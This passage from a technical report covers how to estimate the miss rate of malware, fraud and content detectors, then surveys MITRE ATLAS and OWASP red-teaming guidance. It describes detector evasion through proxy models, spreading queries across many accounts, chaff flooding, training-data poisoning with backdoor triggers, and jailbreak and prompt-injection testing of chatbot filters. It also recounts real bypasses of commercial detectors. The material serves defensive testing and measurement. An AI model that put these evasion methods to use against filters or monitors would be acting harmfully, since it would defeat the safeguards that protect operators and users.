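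Even with suitable detectors, small counts make the estimate unreliable. If A finds 9 items, B finds 5 and 4 of these are found by both, the simple formula implies that about one item was missed by both. Webster and Kemp's exact calculation, which assumes beforehand that every possible total is equally likely, gives an average of 6 missed items with a standard deviation of about 10.

False alarms cause an error in the other direction. If B flags 1,000 items but only 500 are harmful, using all 1,000 in the formula doubles the estimated total to 2,000. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on searching computer-checked proofs, derives the same effect when one list is complete. The estimate is then too high by a factor of one divided by the other list's precision.

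### Planting known harmful items

An operator can also plant harmful test items, called seeded positives, in live traffic and see how many the detector flags. The fraction flagged is an estimate of recall. If the true miss rate is 10%, about 860 seeded positives are enough to estimate it to within a fifth of its value.

The method needs so few items because the operator already knows that every seed is harmful. The system has to intercept any seed the detector misses before it reaches a user, and the operator has to keep the seeds out of the ordinary statistics and the training data. The seeds should also reach the detector the same way real items do, because a detector that uses account age, for instance, may treat a message from a new test account differently.

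Seeds measure recall only for the kinds of item the operator has planted. Suppose the detector catches 97% of familiar attacks and 40% of new ones, and that 30% of the attacks in live traffic are new. Its true miss rate is 20%, but an operator who plants only familiar attacks will measure 3%. Planting both kinds gives the recall for each, but calculating the overall miss rate also requires each kind's share of live attacks, which is hard to measure when the detector misses most of the new ones.

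Real past items are one source of realistic seeds. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes software inspection experiments by Briand and colleagues, in which 25 professionals looked for errors in four documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 errors that its writers had made and the researchers had put back before the inspection. For a detector, the equivalent seeds would be confirmed past misses. After engineers retrain the detector on these misses, the misses mainly test whether it has memorized its training data, so the operator needs new ones. Items from red-team exercises can also serve as seeds.

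### When the labeller misses the same items

All four methods depend on labellers recognising harmful items, and a disguise that fools the detector may fool them too. Suppose labellers recognise 95% of the harmful items that the detector catches but only 20% of those it misses. Even if they looked at every item on the imaginary day, they would count 855 catches and 20 misses. The estimated miss rate would be 2.3%, when the true rate is 10%. Correcting for the labellers' overall recall of 87.5% would not change this estimate, because it would scale both counts by the same factor.

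The two-detector method has the same problem. Of the 500 harmful items that B finds, A misses 50, and labellers would wrongly reject 40 of those as harmless. They would confirm about 428 of the 450 that A catches, so A's miss rate would again appear to be 2.3%. Seeds avoid this problem for individual items because the operator already knows they are harmful, but they won't include kinds of attack that nobody has recognised.

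Pinterest compares its language-model labels with policy experts' labels and has found large differences between models. On one policy, the best model's recall was 18 percentage points higher than the worst model's. Taking a majority vote of three models brought the results closer to a human reviewer's, but a vote can't catch violations that all three models miss. Experts can also be wrong if they see only the same image and text as the models. Checking at least some items against different evidence, such as what a file does when it runs or whether a cardholder later disputes a payment, can reveal misses that both the detector and the labeller marked as harmless.

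## Can the miss rate be estimated with no labels at all?

The methods in the previous section all need somebody to recognise harmful items, either in a sample or when choosing seeds. Other methods use only the detector's scores or the items' features, and can be accurate if new traffic resembles old traffic in the right ways. But a new attack that the detector scores as harmless can multiply the misses while barely changing the estimate.

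### Adding up the scores

A detector's scores are calibrated if each one equals the chance that the item is harmful, so that 2% of all items scoring 0.02 are harmful. Fifty unflagged items with that score would contain one miss on average. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, apply this reasoning to whole batches and call the method confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE):

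- expected misses = sum of the scores of all unflagged items
- expected catches = sum of the scores of all flagged items
- estimated recall = expected catches ÷ (expected catches + expected misses)

The recall formula is an approximation that works well for batches of about 500 items or more. On the imaginary day, suppose the 989,110 unflagged items have an average score of 0.0001 and the 10,890 flagged items an average of 0.0826. Summing the scores in each group gives about 99 misses and 900 catches, so the estimated miss rate is 9.9%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

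The actual number of misses varies by chance even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. With 99 expected misses, the standard deviation is about 10, so on 95% of days the number would fall between about 80 and 118.

But few classifiers produce calibrated scores on their own, so engineers usually fit a correction on labelled past items. To confirm that 1 in 10,000 unflagged items is harmful, to within 20%, they would need the same 950,000 labels as a plain random sample, or fewer with better sampling. So although CBPE doesn't need new labels each day, it depends on many past labels.

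Small calibration errors matter much more for recall than for accuracy. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) prove that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, which is the average gap between scores and true probabilities. A calibration error of 0.001 would put the accuracy estimate for the imaginary day off by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if that error came entirely from unflagged items whose scores were too low, there would be 1,000 extra misses, and recall would be 45% instead of 90%.

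Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight public datasets, drawing 1,000 random batches of 500 records from each. In a dataset on unemployment, the scores were well calibrated and 3.4% of the records were positive, or only about 17 per batch. The true recall was 32.5%. CBPE's estimates of it were off by only 1.2 points on average, but the errors for single batches had a 95% range of about ±18 points, so errors in opposite directions must have cancelled out in the average.

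Across the datasets, the overall calibration error correlated strongly with the error in estimated accuracy (0.96) but only weakly with the error in estimated recall (0.20). An operator who checks that a detector is well calibrated overall therefore learns little about how far to trust its estimated recall.

### An attack that scores near zero

If 500 extra harmful items arrive each day and the detector gives them an average score of 0.0001, the same as ordinary mail, misses rise from 100 to 600 and the miss rate from 10% to 40%. The new items add only 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 to the expected number of misses, so CBPE still estimates 99 misses, with a range of 80 to 118, and a miss rate of 9.9%. The detector misses these items because their scores are too low, and CBPE calculates its estimate as if those scores were correct.

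The estimate also changes little when attacks score just below the threshold. In the previous section's example, the 10,000 items in that band included 60 misses, so calibrated scores there average 0.006. If the 500 new items landed in that band, they would raise the expected number of misses by only 3. But they would also raise the number of items in the band from 10,000 to 10,500, an increase of five times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. An operator would therefore get a clearer warning from counting the items in each score band than from the estimated miss rate, as long as harmless traffic in the band is fairly steady.

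### Same data, different labels

No formula can determine the miss rate from unlabelled data alone. Suppose a day's traffic includes 500 messages about parcel deliveries, which could be genuine or sent by criminals, with exactly the same features either way. The detector passes all 500 in both cases, so the miss rate is 10% if they are genuine and 40% if criminals sent them. A method that uses only unlabelled data has to give the same answer for both. If it answers 25%, it is wrong by 15 points each time, and any other answer is wrong by more than that in at least one case. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because that data would also be the same in both cases.

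Białek and colleagues therefore describe the task as impossible without some assumption about how the data change. Kivimäki and colleagues call it "fundamentally unidentifiable" under concept drift, which is a change in the chance that an item with given features is harmful. This holds even for someone who knows everything about the old data and the features of all the new items. They describe concept drift as typical of adversarial settings such as fraud detection.

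Each label-free method therefore relies on something staying the same. In the table, confidence means the probability the detector assigns to its own decision, so an unflagged item with a score of 0.01 has a confidence of 0.99.

| Method | What it uses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CBPE | Sum of the scores | Scores still equal the chance of harm |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | Change in average confidence | Accuracy changes by the same amount as confidence |
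| Average threshold confidence (ATC) | Share of items above a confidence cut-off | The cut-off that matched past accuracy still matches it |
| Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) | Scores recalibrated for the new traffic | Items with the same features are as likely to be harmful as before |
| Black box shift detection | Change in the detector's outputs | Only prevalence has changed, and each class looks as it did before |
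| Disagreement monitoring (D3M) | Disagreement between plausible classifiers | The rule that makes an item harmful is the same, and harmful changes increase disagreement |
| Batched distances | Differences in features | Changes that matter affect the features |

Black box shift detection assumes that only prevalence changes. Under that assumption recall stays the same, which rules out the drop in recall that an operator is worried about.

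Białek and colleagues propose PAPE, a method meant to keep the scores calibrated when the mix of items changes. It trains a classifier to tell old items from new, as some drift tests do, and gives more weight to old labelled items that resemble new ones. With equal numbers of old and new items, an old item that the classifier rates 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. PAPE then refits the calibration on the weighted items and applies CBPE to the new scores. In tests on 959 combinations of US census data and models, it estimated accuracy, F1 and AUC better than all the methods they compared it with. But PAPE can't give more weight to a kind of attack that has no labelled examples in the old data.

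### A test on chest X-rays

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, by Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), is a useful independent test because it covers recall as well as accuracy. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public X-ray collections, then applied them to images from the other two. CBPE was considerably worse at estimating recall than accuracy and failed badly on precision and F1.

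Applying ATC separately to flagged and unflagged images gave better results. For unflagged images, the method uses labelled data to set a confidence cut-off so that the share of images above it equals the share that were truly healthy. On the imaginary day, 99.99% of unflagged items are harmless, so the cut-off would separate the 100 highest-scoring unflagged items from the rest. After that, the estimated number of misses is the number of unflagged items that score at least that high, so an attack that scores near zero isn't counted.

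Flühmann and colleagues also added white bars to some images so that a classifier would learn to associate the bars with disease. When they then made images that broke this pattern more common, performance fell. The estimates fell too, but not far enough. In another experiment, they changed the share of patients with one condition from 38% to values between 5% and 95%. True recall stayed constant, but the estimates from CBPE and from their own methods drifted away from it. A detector's estimated miss rate could therefore change just because attackers sent more or fewer of their usual items.

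### Disagreement between classifiers

Some methods give up on estimating a rate and only try to detect that a model has become worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) relies on the idea that classifiers which fit the old data equally well will mostly agree on familiar items, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. It has three steps:

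1. **Train.** Engineers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each item. The average of these outputs determines the deployed model's decision.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a random batch of familiar items, draws 5,000 sets of plausible decisions and measures how often each set differs from the deployed model's decisions. It records the highest disagreement rate, then repeats the process until it has 1,000 such rates.
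3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new items in the same way. It raises an alarm if that rate is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded ones.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M that searches all classifiers with a low error rate on the old data, whereas D3M itself samples only some of them. If a change does no harm, as measured by disagreement, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. For harmful changes, the number of new items needed for the guarantee is proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ε is the deployed model's error rate on familiar data and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement with the deployed model that any of the low-error classifiers shows on the new data. This guarantee is useful only if ξ is larger than 2ε.

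That condition is very hard to meet when harmful items are rare. The detector on the imaginary day has an error rate of 1%, so disagreement would have to rise by more than 2 percentage points. Even if every harmful item changed completely, the traffic as a whole would shift by at most 0.1 points, and ξ can't exceed that shift. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can fail no matter how much data it has. If the most extreme classifiers disagree with the deployed model no more on new items than on old ones, D3M's chance of detecting a harmful change is about as low as its false-alarm rate.

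The hospital data came from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms over that period compared with other methods. In a second test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in more and more patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the drop. The change was easy to detect because age was one of the features and deaths were almost ten times as common among the older patients. Changes caused by attackers may be harder to detect, because attackers try to make their items look ordinary.

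D3M was less reliable on small batches. With 50 patients from a heart-disease dataset, it detected a known deterioration 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points across training runs. A classifier trained to tell old patients from new detected it 98% of the time. With 200 patients, D3M reached 99%. These averages leave out training runs in which D3M raised false alarms on more than 10% of familiar batches, so an operator would need to check its false-alarm rate on such batches before relying on it.

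### Batched distances at American Express

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) uses the term "statistical process control" for its drift test. The term is related to control charts, which factories use to plot a measurement over time and investigate when it leaves its normal range, but the test doesn't use a chart. It divides the training data, a reference window and the new data into equal batches, then measures how far each training batch is from one reference batch and one new batch. If nothing has changed, the two distances are equal on average. A paired t-test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

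The main benefit of batching is speed. Comparing every item in one window of 10,000 with every item in another takes 100 million comparisons, while comparing 100 pairs of 100-item batches takes one million.

The method comes from a card company, but the published tests use only simulated data with 100 normally distributed features. With MMD as the distance, the test detected a shift of 0.04 standard deviations in every feature in 99% of runs, but a shift of 0.01 in only 4%, close to the 3% false-alarm rate. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another distance measure, was much better at detecting changes in the correlations between features but missed over 90% of the shifts in averages. An operator would have to guess which kind of change to expect or run several versions of the test.

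In these simulations, every item changed. If only the harmful 0.1% had changed, they would have had to move by 40 standard deviations in every feature to shift the averages by 0.04. The test also doesn't estimate the miss rate.

### Deciding what to label

None of these papers tests its method on malware, payment fraud or moderated posts. The rarest positive class in the CBPE tests was in the unemployment dataset, at 3.4%, which is still 34 times the prevalence on the imaginary day. Operators shouldn't report a label-free estimate as a detector's miss rate, and a steady estimate is no evidence that the detector still works.

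Scores are more useful for deciding which items people should check. If the band just below the threshold grows from 10,000 to 10,500 items, reviewers can label a random sample of 200. They would normally find about one miss, but if the extra 500 items are all harmful, they will find about 11. The cause of the increase will then be clear after about half an hour of labelling, at ten seconds an item.

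The sum of the scores in each band can also replace the pilot sample in stratified sampling, as long as every band still gets some labels. Even the lowest band needs them, because they can reveal misses that the scores don't predict. The design in the previous section put 24,920 labels there and expected to find 0.3 misses. If the scores were right, three or more would turn up only about 0.3% of the time, while the attack that added 500 items scoring near zero would produce about 14.

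## What is in the MITRE ATLAS matrix, and which parts concern detectors?

An attack that scores near zero can multiply a detector's misses without changing most of the measurements described so far. MITRE ATLAS lists ways attackers might prepare such an attack, along with many other attacks on AI systems. The small part that concerns detectors is useful because it includes the steps before an evasion, some of which a defender can notice.

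### How the matrix is organised

A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's aim, such as Reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. The July 2026 data file, MITRE ATLAS (2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations (countermeasures), along with case studies of attacks and tests. Every entry has a code. For example, Craft Adversarial Data is AML.T0043, and its sub-technique Manual Modification is AML.T0043.003.

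ATLAS borrows much of its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have a counterpart there. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI and cover most of the preparation for an attack on a detector. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, but ATLAS still used the old name in July.

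Each technique has one or more platform labels. Predictive AI covers models that classify or score inputs, including most detectors. Generative AI covers language models and similar systems, and Agentic AI covers systems that act through software tools. A fourth label, Enterprise, mostly marks techniques, such as phishing, that attackers also use against ordinary IT systems.

Techniques also have a maturity grade, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The July 2026 file grades all 178 techniques and sub-techniques:

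- **Feasible (18):** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated (92):** testers have shown it in an exercise on a realistic system.
- **Realized (68):** attackers have used it in a real incident.

### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The table compares an early release, described in MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021), with two recent ones.

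| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 |

The total number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by 65 in the four years to September 2025 and by 66 in the next ten months. Releases are now monthly, so any count should include its date.

Much of the recent growth concerns AI agents. The September 2025 release added techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, a security company. By July 2026, 27 entries had only the Agentic AI label, compared with nine that had only the Predictive AI label. All but one of the 27 dated from September 2025 or later.

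In February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) described how MITRE had mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to find techniques that attackers depend on. ATLAS had added four OpenClaw case studies three days earlier and classed all four as exercises, so "incident" can include a researcher's demonstration. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) is also developing ready-made attack scenarios for testers, and the first ones include prompt injection against company chatbots (MITRE CTID, 2026).

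### The route to an evasion

The technique closest to this report's subject is Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), in which an attacker gets a model to misjudge an item. ATLAS lists evading malware detection as an example and grades the technique as realized. An attacker would usually use several other techniques first. The table lists them in a typical order, though an attacker can skip steps. The last column combines points from ATLAS with inferences from each method.

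| Step | Main techniques | What a defender might see |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) | Usually nothing, apart from downloads from the defender's own servers |
| Gain access to the model | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040), AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | New accounts and their queries, or nothing if the attacker has a copy |
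| Build a stand-in model | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Heavy querying if the attacker copies the live detector, otherwise nothing |
| Prepare altered items | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Many similar items from one source, or nothing if the work is offline |
| Check that they work | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | A handful of queries at most |
| Evade the detector | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | An unflagged item in the logs |

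Attackers can learn a lot from research papers and company blogs. Many organisations train a publicly available type of model on their own data, and an attacker who knows the type can build a more realistic stand-in for the organisation's model. ATLAS therefore recommends publishing less about models in production, though this also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the detector.

Access ranges from full knowledge of the model's internal numbers to the ability to submit items and see the results. An attacker may submit items through an inference API, which lets other programs query the model, or through an ordinary product that contains a model. Some products also expose scores that their users don't need, and ATLAS lists finding these as a separate technique, Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063). If a change to an item lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.91, the attacker learns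 that the change helped, which the label alone would not show because the detector flagged both versions. One mitigation is to withhold scores or make them less precise.

An attacker can experiment on a stand-in model, which ATLAS calls a proxy, instead of on the live detector. The attacker can train a proxy on public data, use an existing model, or submit many items to the live detector and train a new model on its outputs. If the proxy is similar enough to the live detector, items that evade one will probably evade the other. Of the three methods, only querying the live detector necessarily produces traffic that the defender can see.

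How an attacker can alter an item also depends on access. An attacker with full access can calculate which changes lower the score most. One with only query access has to try changes and watch the results, which ATLAS describes as generally less effective and needing more queries. Of the five sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data, ATLAS grades only Manual Modification, or changing an item by hand, as realized. It grades the other four as demonstrated, including the mathematical methods that much of the research focuses on.

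Trial and error on a live detector gives a defender the best chance of noticing an attack early. If an attacker needs 2,000 queries in a day, that is 0.2% of traffic on a service that handles a million items a day, but 2,000 similar items from one account would be easy to spot. If the attacker spreads them over 200 accounts, each account sends only ten. ATLAS recommends limiting queries per user and monitoring for attackers who use many accounts to get round the limits. It notes that limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or work on an offline copy.

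The final check may take a single query, or none if the attacker has a copy of the model. A defender may therefore first encounter the attack when it succeeds, and a lack of visible probing in the logs is only weak evidence that nobody is preparing one. If the operator has kept items and their scores, analysts who later learn of a new method can search past traffic for it and count the misses.

### Related techniques under other headings

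ATLAS labels Evade AI Model and Craft Adversarial Data only as Predictive AI, so anyone testing a detector that screens chatbot prompts will miss both if they look only under Generative AI. The closest entries there are LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which includes bypassing a model's guardrails, and LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), which means hiding malicious instructions from people or filters. The tester needs the techniques under both labels because the detector is a classifier that guards a language model.

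Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (AML.T0097) has only the Enterprise label, but it can affect the labels used to measure a detector. Some malicious programs check whether they are running in an analyst's sandbox and hide what they do if they are. If the detector has already let such a file through, the analyst may label it harmless, and the miss will not be counted.

Attackers can also cause misses indirectly by flooding a detector with items that set off false alarms. ATLAS lists this as Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) and grades it only as feasible. On the imaginary day in the first section, the detector raises 10,890 flags. If attackers add another 10,890 false alarms and reviewers can check only half of the total, picked at random, they will confirm about 450 harmful items instead of 900, even though the detector's recall hasn't changed.

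### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also interfere with a detector before it makes a decision. In Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), graded as realized, they add, remove or change training examples, alter labels, or manipulate the feedback a model learns from. The effects can last after the operator deletes the bad data, because the model has already learned from it.

This doesn't always require breaking into anything. If a mail service learns from its users' "not spam" reports, spammers could submit such reports from accounts they control. A detector that retrains on its own labels, like the jailbreak detector described earlier, has a similar weakness, because attackers can send it many items of a kind it already misses.

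Poisoning can lower recall for one kind of item or for all of them. It can also create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except on items that contain a particular trigger. Suppose a detector misses 10% of ordinary harmful items and every harmful item with the trigger. If attackers use the trigger in a fifth of their items, the true miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%. A test on past attacks or seeded positives that lack the trigger will still give a miss rate of 10%.

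ATLAS recommends cleaning training data before each round of training, recording where the data came from and testing models for backdoors. It also recommends monitoring for drift as a possible sign of tampering. Drift tests are likely to miss a small amount of poisoned data for the same reason that they miss changes in a rare class, so the record of where data came from is probably more useful. An operator who discovers one bad source can use the record to remove everything that came from it and retrain.

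One ATLAS case study concerns VirusTotal, an antivirus-scanning service whose verdicts researchers often use as labels. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single file and submitted them within a short time. Some of the variants could not run but still counted as members of the family. A detector trained on such a collection could give far too much weight to that family, although the ATLAS summary gives no measured effect on any detector.

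### Tests on real detectors

Researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company, tested two of Cylance's antivirus products in 2019. They found that adding a single piece of text to malicious files caused the AI detector to pass them. The same text worked on different files, so anyone who learned it could have reused it without understanding the model. The ATLAS summary doesn't specify how much the researchers knew about the model's internals.

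In the same year, researchers at Silent Break Security got malicious emails past Proofpoint's email filter. They built an imitation of its scoring model, then used what they learned from it to write emails that the live filter scored favourably. The weakness was that outsiders could learn enough about the filter's scoring to reproduce it. The US National Vulnerability Database lists this weakness as CVE-2019-20634, as it would an ordinary software flaw.

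In 2021, Kaspersky's machine-learning team attacked one of the company's malware detectors. The team had grey-box access, meaning it knew which features the detector used but could not see the model. This is a realistic assumption for a product that computes those features on the customer's computer and sends them to the company's servers. Most of the altered malware files evaded detection, so keeping the model secret was not enough to protect it.

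The ATLAS summaries include no response from Cylance or Proofpoint, but some newer entries describe what the vendor did. After Zenity's researchers got a test agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to leak customer data, Microsoft quickly fixed the problem. According to ATLAS, the original prompts no longer work, but others might. Similarly, blocking one known bypass of a detector doesn't show that the underlying weakness is gone.

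Two further cases involve real attackers. In December 2022, Norton Research Group found phishing pages with altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The altered logos got past the part of the detector that compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands, but other parts flagged the pages. In June 2025, Check Point Research found a malware prototype containing instructions aimed at malware detectors based on language models. The instructions didn't work on the models Check Point tried.

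The phishing case supports another ATLAS recommendation, to combine several different models so that fooling one is not enough. But it is only one case, and the attackers may not have known about the other components. An adaptive attacker who did know could have tried to fool those too.

### What the matrix leaves out

ATLAS doesn't give success rates for its techniques or estimate how often attackers use them. A grade of "realized" means only that attackers have used a technique in at least one real incident, not that it works against a particular detector. The number of entries doesn't measure risk either. ATLAS has three times as many entries for agents alone as for predictive models alone, largely because its contributors have been working on agents.

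Of the first 58 ATLAS case studies, 40 are exercises and 18 are incidents. Seven involve attempts to evade models that detect malware, malicious network traffic, spam or phishing. Five of those seven are exercises, and the testers succeeded in all of them. In the other two, which are incidents, the attack failed against the full system or against the models that researchers tried. These results don't show that testers are better than criminals, because the case studies are a selected sample. Researchers have little reason to publish a test in which they failed to evade the detector, and a successful evasion that nobody notices can't become a case study. The five exercises also date from 2019 to 2021, and the products have probably changed since then.

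A list of techniques that a company has "covered" is also weak evidence of protection. A case study in MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* looked at 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and found that mapping them to ATT&CK did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. The study didn't examine ATLAS, but ATLAS likely has the same problem. A tester who tried one hand-altered file and a tester who tried 1,000 files optimised against a stand-in model could both mark Evade AI Model as covered. ATLAS also doesn't measure how much any of its mitigations reduces the chance of a successful attack.

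In July 2026, ATLAS added red-teaming to its list of mitigations. The entry advises testers to choose relevant techniques from the matrix and rank them by likelihood and severity. The matrix includes neither, so testers have to estimate both from their own incident records, their knowledge of the system and the results of earlier tests.

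## What does OWASP guidance tell testers to do?

ATLAS lists attack techniques, but testers have to decide which to try, how much effort to spend and what counts as a pass. OWASP's guidance covers more of those decisions, in several documents with different purposes. Most of them are about applications built on language models rather than about classifiers.

- OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a 384-page online guide to securing AI systems. OWASP says that it shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the European Union's AI Act. Its testing chapter, OWASP's *AI security testing*, covers predictive models, such as fraud detectors, as well as generative ones.
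- OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) introduces red-teaming for generative AI and includes checklists.
- The GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which OWASP released in mid-2026, sets out a hands-on method for the same kind of system.
- The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks to applications that use large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August.

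OWASP also has criteria for choosing a red-teaming company or tool, meant to help buyers recognise superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. A separate AI Testing Guide has reached version 1, according to Hacker Noob Tips, and covers reliability and responsible deployment as well as security.

### Testing the detector itself

Of these, the AI Exchange is the most useful for testing a malware or fraud detector. In the testing chapter, OWASP recommends ordinary penetration tests of the software around a model, a performance check on items with known answers, and simulated attacks on the model. The performance check can show that poisoned training data has changed a detector's behaviour, but it won't reveal a backdoor if the test items lack the trigger. For predictive models, the main attacks to simulate are evasion, copying the model and poisoning.

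The evasion test covers three questions:

- Can an altered item cause a wrong result with unacceptable consequences?
- Can the system limit or stop an attacker's search for such items, for example by restricting queries or detecting the search?
- Can an attacker build a stand-in model and use it to prepare the attack?

Whether the operator can stop the search depends on how well they monitor use of the detector, so testers should record whether anyone noticed their probing and, if so, after how many queries.

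Testers first decide what counts as a realistic altered item. OWASP's examples, such as a limit on how far pixels may change, mostly concern images and sound. For malware, a more sensible condition is that the altered file still runs and does its damage. For payment fraud, the money must still reach the criminal. The item also has to get past any other checks, such as anomaly detection and human review.

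Testers choose how to search based on what a realistic attacker would have: full access to the model's internals, only its outputs, a stand-in model, or just knowledge of the subject. They start from known items that the detector classifies correctly. They can skip the full-access search if an attacker is very unlikely to obtain the model, and they can stop once they find a realistic item that would do unacceptable harm. Otherwise, they continue until they have put in as much effort as the attacker they are worried about would.

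OWASP illustrates this with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester considers theft of the model unlikely and begins with a search that uses only its outputs. The search finds a few wrong answers, but they are either unrealistic or harmless. The tester has no similar model to work with but does have access to a database of horse photographs. The assumed attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester spends that time training a stand-in model. Some of the images that fool the stand-in also fool the real model, and one would cause unacceptable harm. The model therefore fails the test, though it would have passed if the tester had stopped after the first search.

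One realistic and sufficiently harmful item is often enough for a system to fail the test, but OWASP notes that some uses may require a series or a whole class of such items. One ransomware file can lock every computer in a company, so a malware detector might fail the test after a single evasion. A spammer has to get thousands of messages through, so a spam filter could reasonably pass if each message that evaded it took an hour of work.

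OWASP advises people who test AI agents to confirm first that controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. The same applies to detectors, which miss some harmful items even when nobody has altered them. Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of harmful items and misses 13 of 100 altered ones. Chance alone would produce 13 or more misses about one time in five, so the alterations may have had no effect. If it missed 130 of 1,000 altered items, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

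Testers also need to submit harmless items to check that a defence against evasion hasn't caused too many false alarms. OWASP calls this positive testing.

The available software limits what testers can do. OWASP reviews five open-source tools for attacking predictive models, and only two support tabular data, such as payment records. The others work on images or text. None of the reviews has a category for program files. This matters for malware because changing a number in a table of features is much easier than producing a working file with those features. OWASP also warns that such tools mostly reproduce published attacks and won't necessarily protect against new ones.

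### Testing an application that contains a detector

In a customer-service chatbot, the filter that screens prompts is only one of several defences. A jailbreak can get past it and still fail because the language model refuses to answer. Suppose testers send 100 attacks. The filter blocks 70, the model refuses 24 of the others, and 6 succeed. The attack success rate is 6%, but the filter's miss rate is 30%. If the company switches to a model that refuses only 12 of those 30 attacks, 18 will succeed, although the filter hasn't changed. Testers therefore need to log the filter's decision on every attack as well as the final outcome.

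The January 2025 *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* mainly covers whole applications. It divides the work into four parts and discusses detectors mostly in the second and third.

| Part | What testers examine | Where a detector comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Bias, alignment, resistance to attack and the security of the training process | Only if the detector is itself a language model |
| Implementation | Guardrails, retrieved documents and other controls around the model | Evasion of content filters, consistency across languages, conflicts between filter rules |
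| System | Infrastructure, outside components and links to other software | Blind spots in monitoring, coverage of alerts |
| Runtime | How people and AI agents interact with the system, and the effects on business processes | Staff who trust the system too much |

The *Guide* has one piece of advice that applies directly to detectors. For content-moderation filters, OWASP suggests writing harmful test items by hand instead of trying to get the application's language model to produce them. Testers can then test the filter even if the model refuses every request. Testers who use automated tools still need to check the results themselves, because the tools can mislabel an attack as a success or a failure.

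OWASP describes the *Guide* as an introductory primer. Its checklists name topics, such as "testing multi-language filter consistency", but don't specify a number of attempts or a passing score. As with ATLAS, a completed checklist therefore doesn't show how thorough a test was. The *Guide* does acknowledge that generative AI gives variable results, so a test needs statistical thresholds instead of a single pass or fail.

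The AI Exchange is more specific about how to test for prompt injection. Testers should collect known attacks, adapt them to the application and pair each one with an automatic check for whether it worked. They should send the attacks through the application's normal interface, not directly to the model, so that the production filters can act on them. The model version, permissions and settings should match those in production, and testers should run each attack several times.

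The automatic check is itself a small detector with errors. In one of OWASP's examples, testers ask a chatbot for someone's phone number, and the check looks for any series of digits in the reply, so a reply containing only an order number would count as a successful attack. OWASP notes that some harmful replies have no obvious pattern, so finding them takes a language model or a person.

If an attack fails, the filter may have recognised it, so testers also try variations. OWASP describes this as essentially an evasion test of the filter. It gives little weight to the effort involved, because tools for producing variations are widely available and attackers with a serious goal will put in the work. That assumption is reasonable for severe harm, but effort is still worth recording when testing a detector, because it can show whether a new version of the detector is harder to evade than the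 old one.

An attack that succeeds but triggers an alert may be an acceptable risk if staff can respond in time. For example, a bank may be able to stop a suspicious payment an hour after the alert, but an alert about a chatbot's answer comes too late if the user has already read it.

### The 2026 manual

The GenAI Red Teaming Manual turns this kind of advice into a full procedure. NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that contributed to it, describes eight phases:

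1. **Planning and scoping.** The team agrees on objectives, skills and rules.
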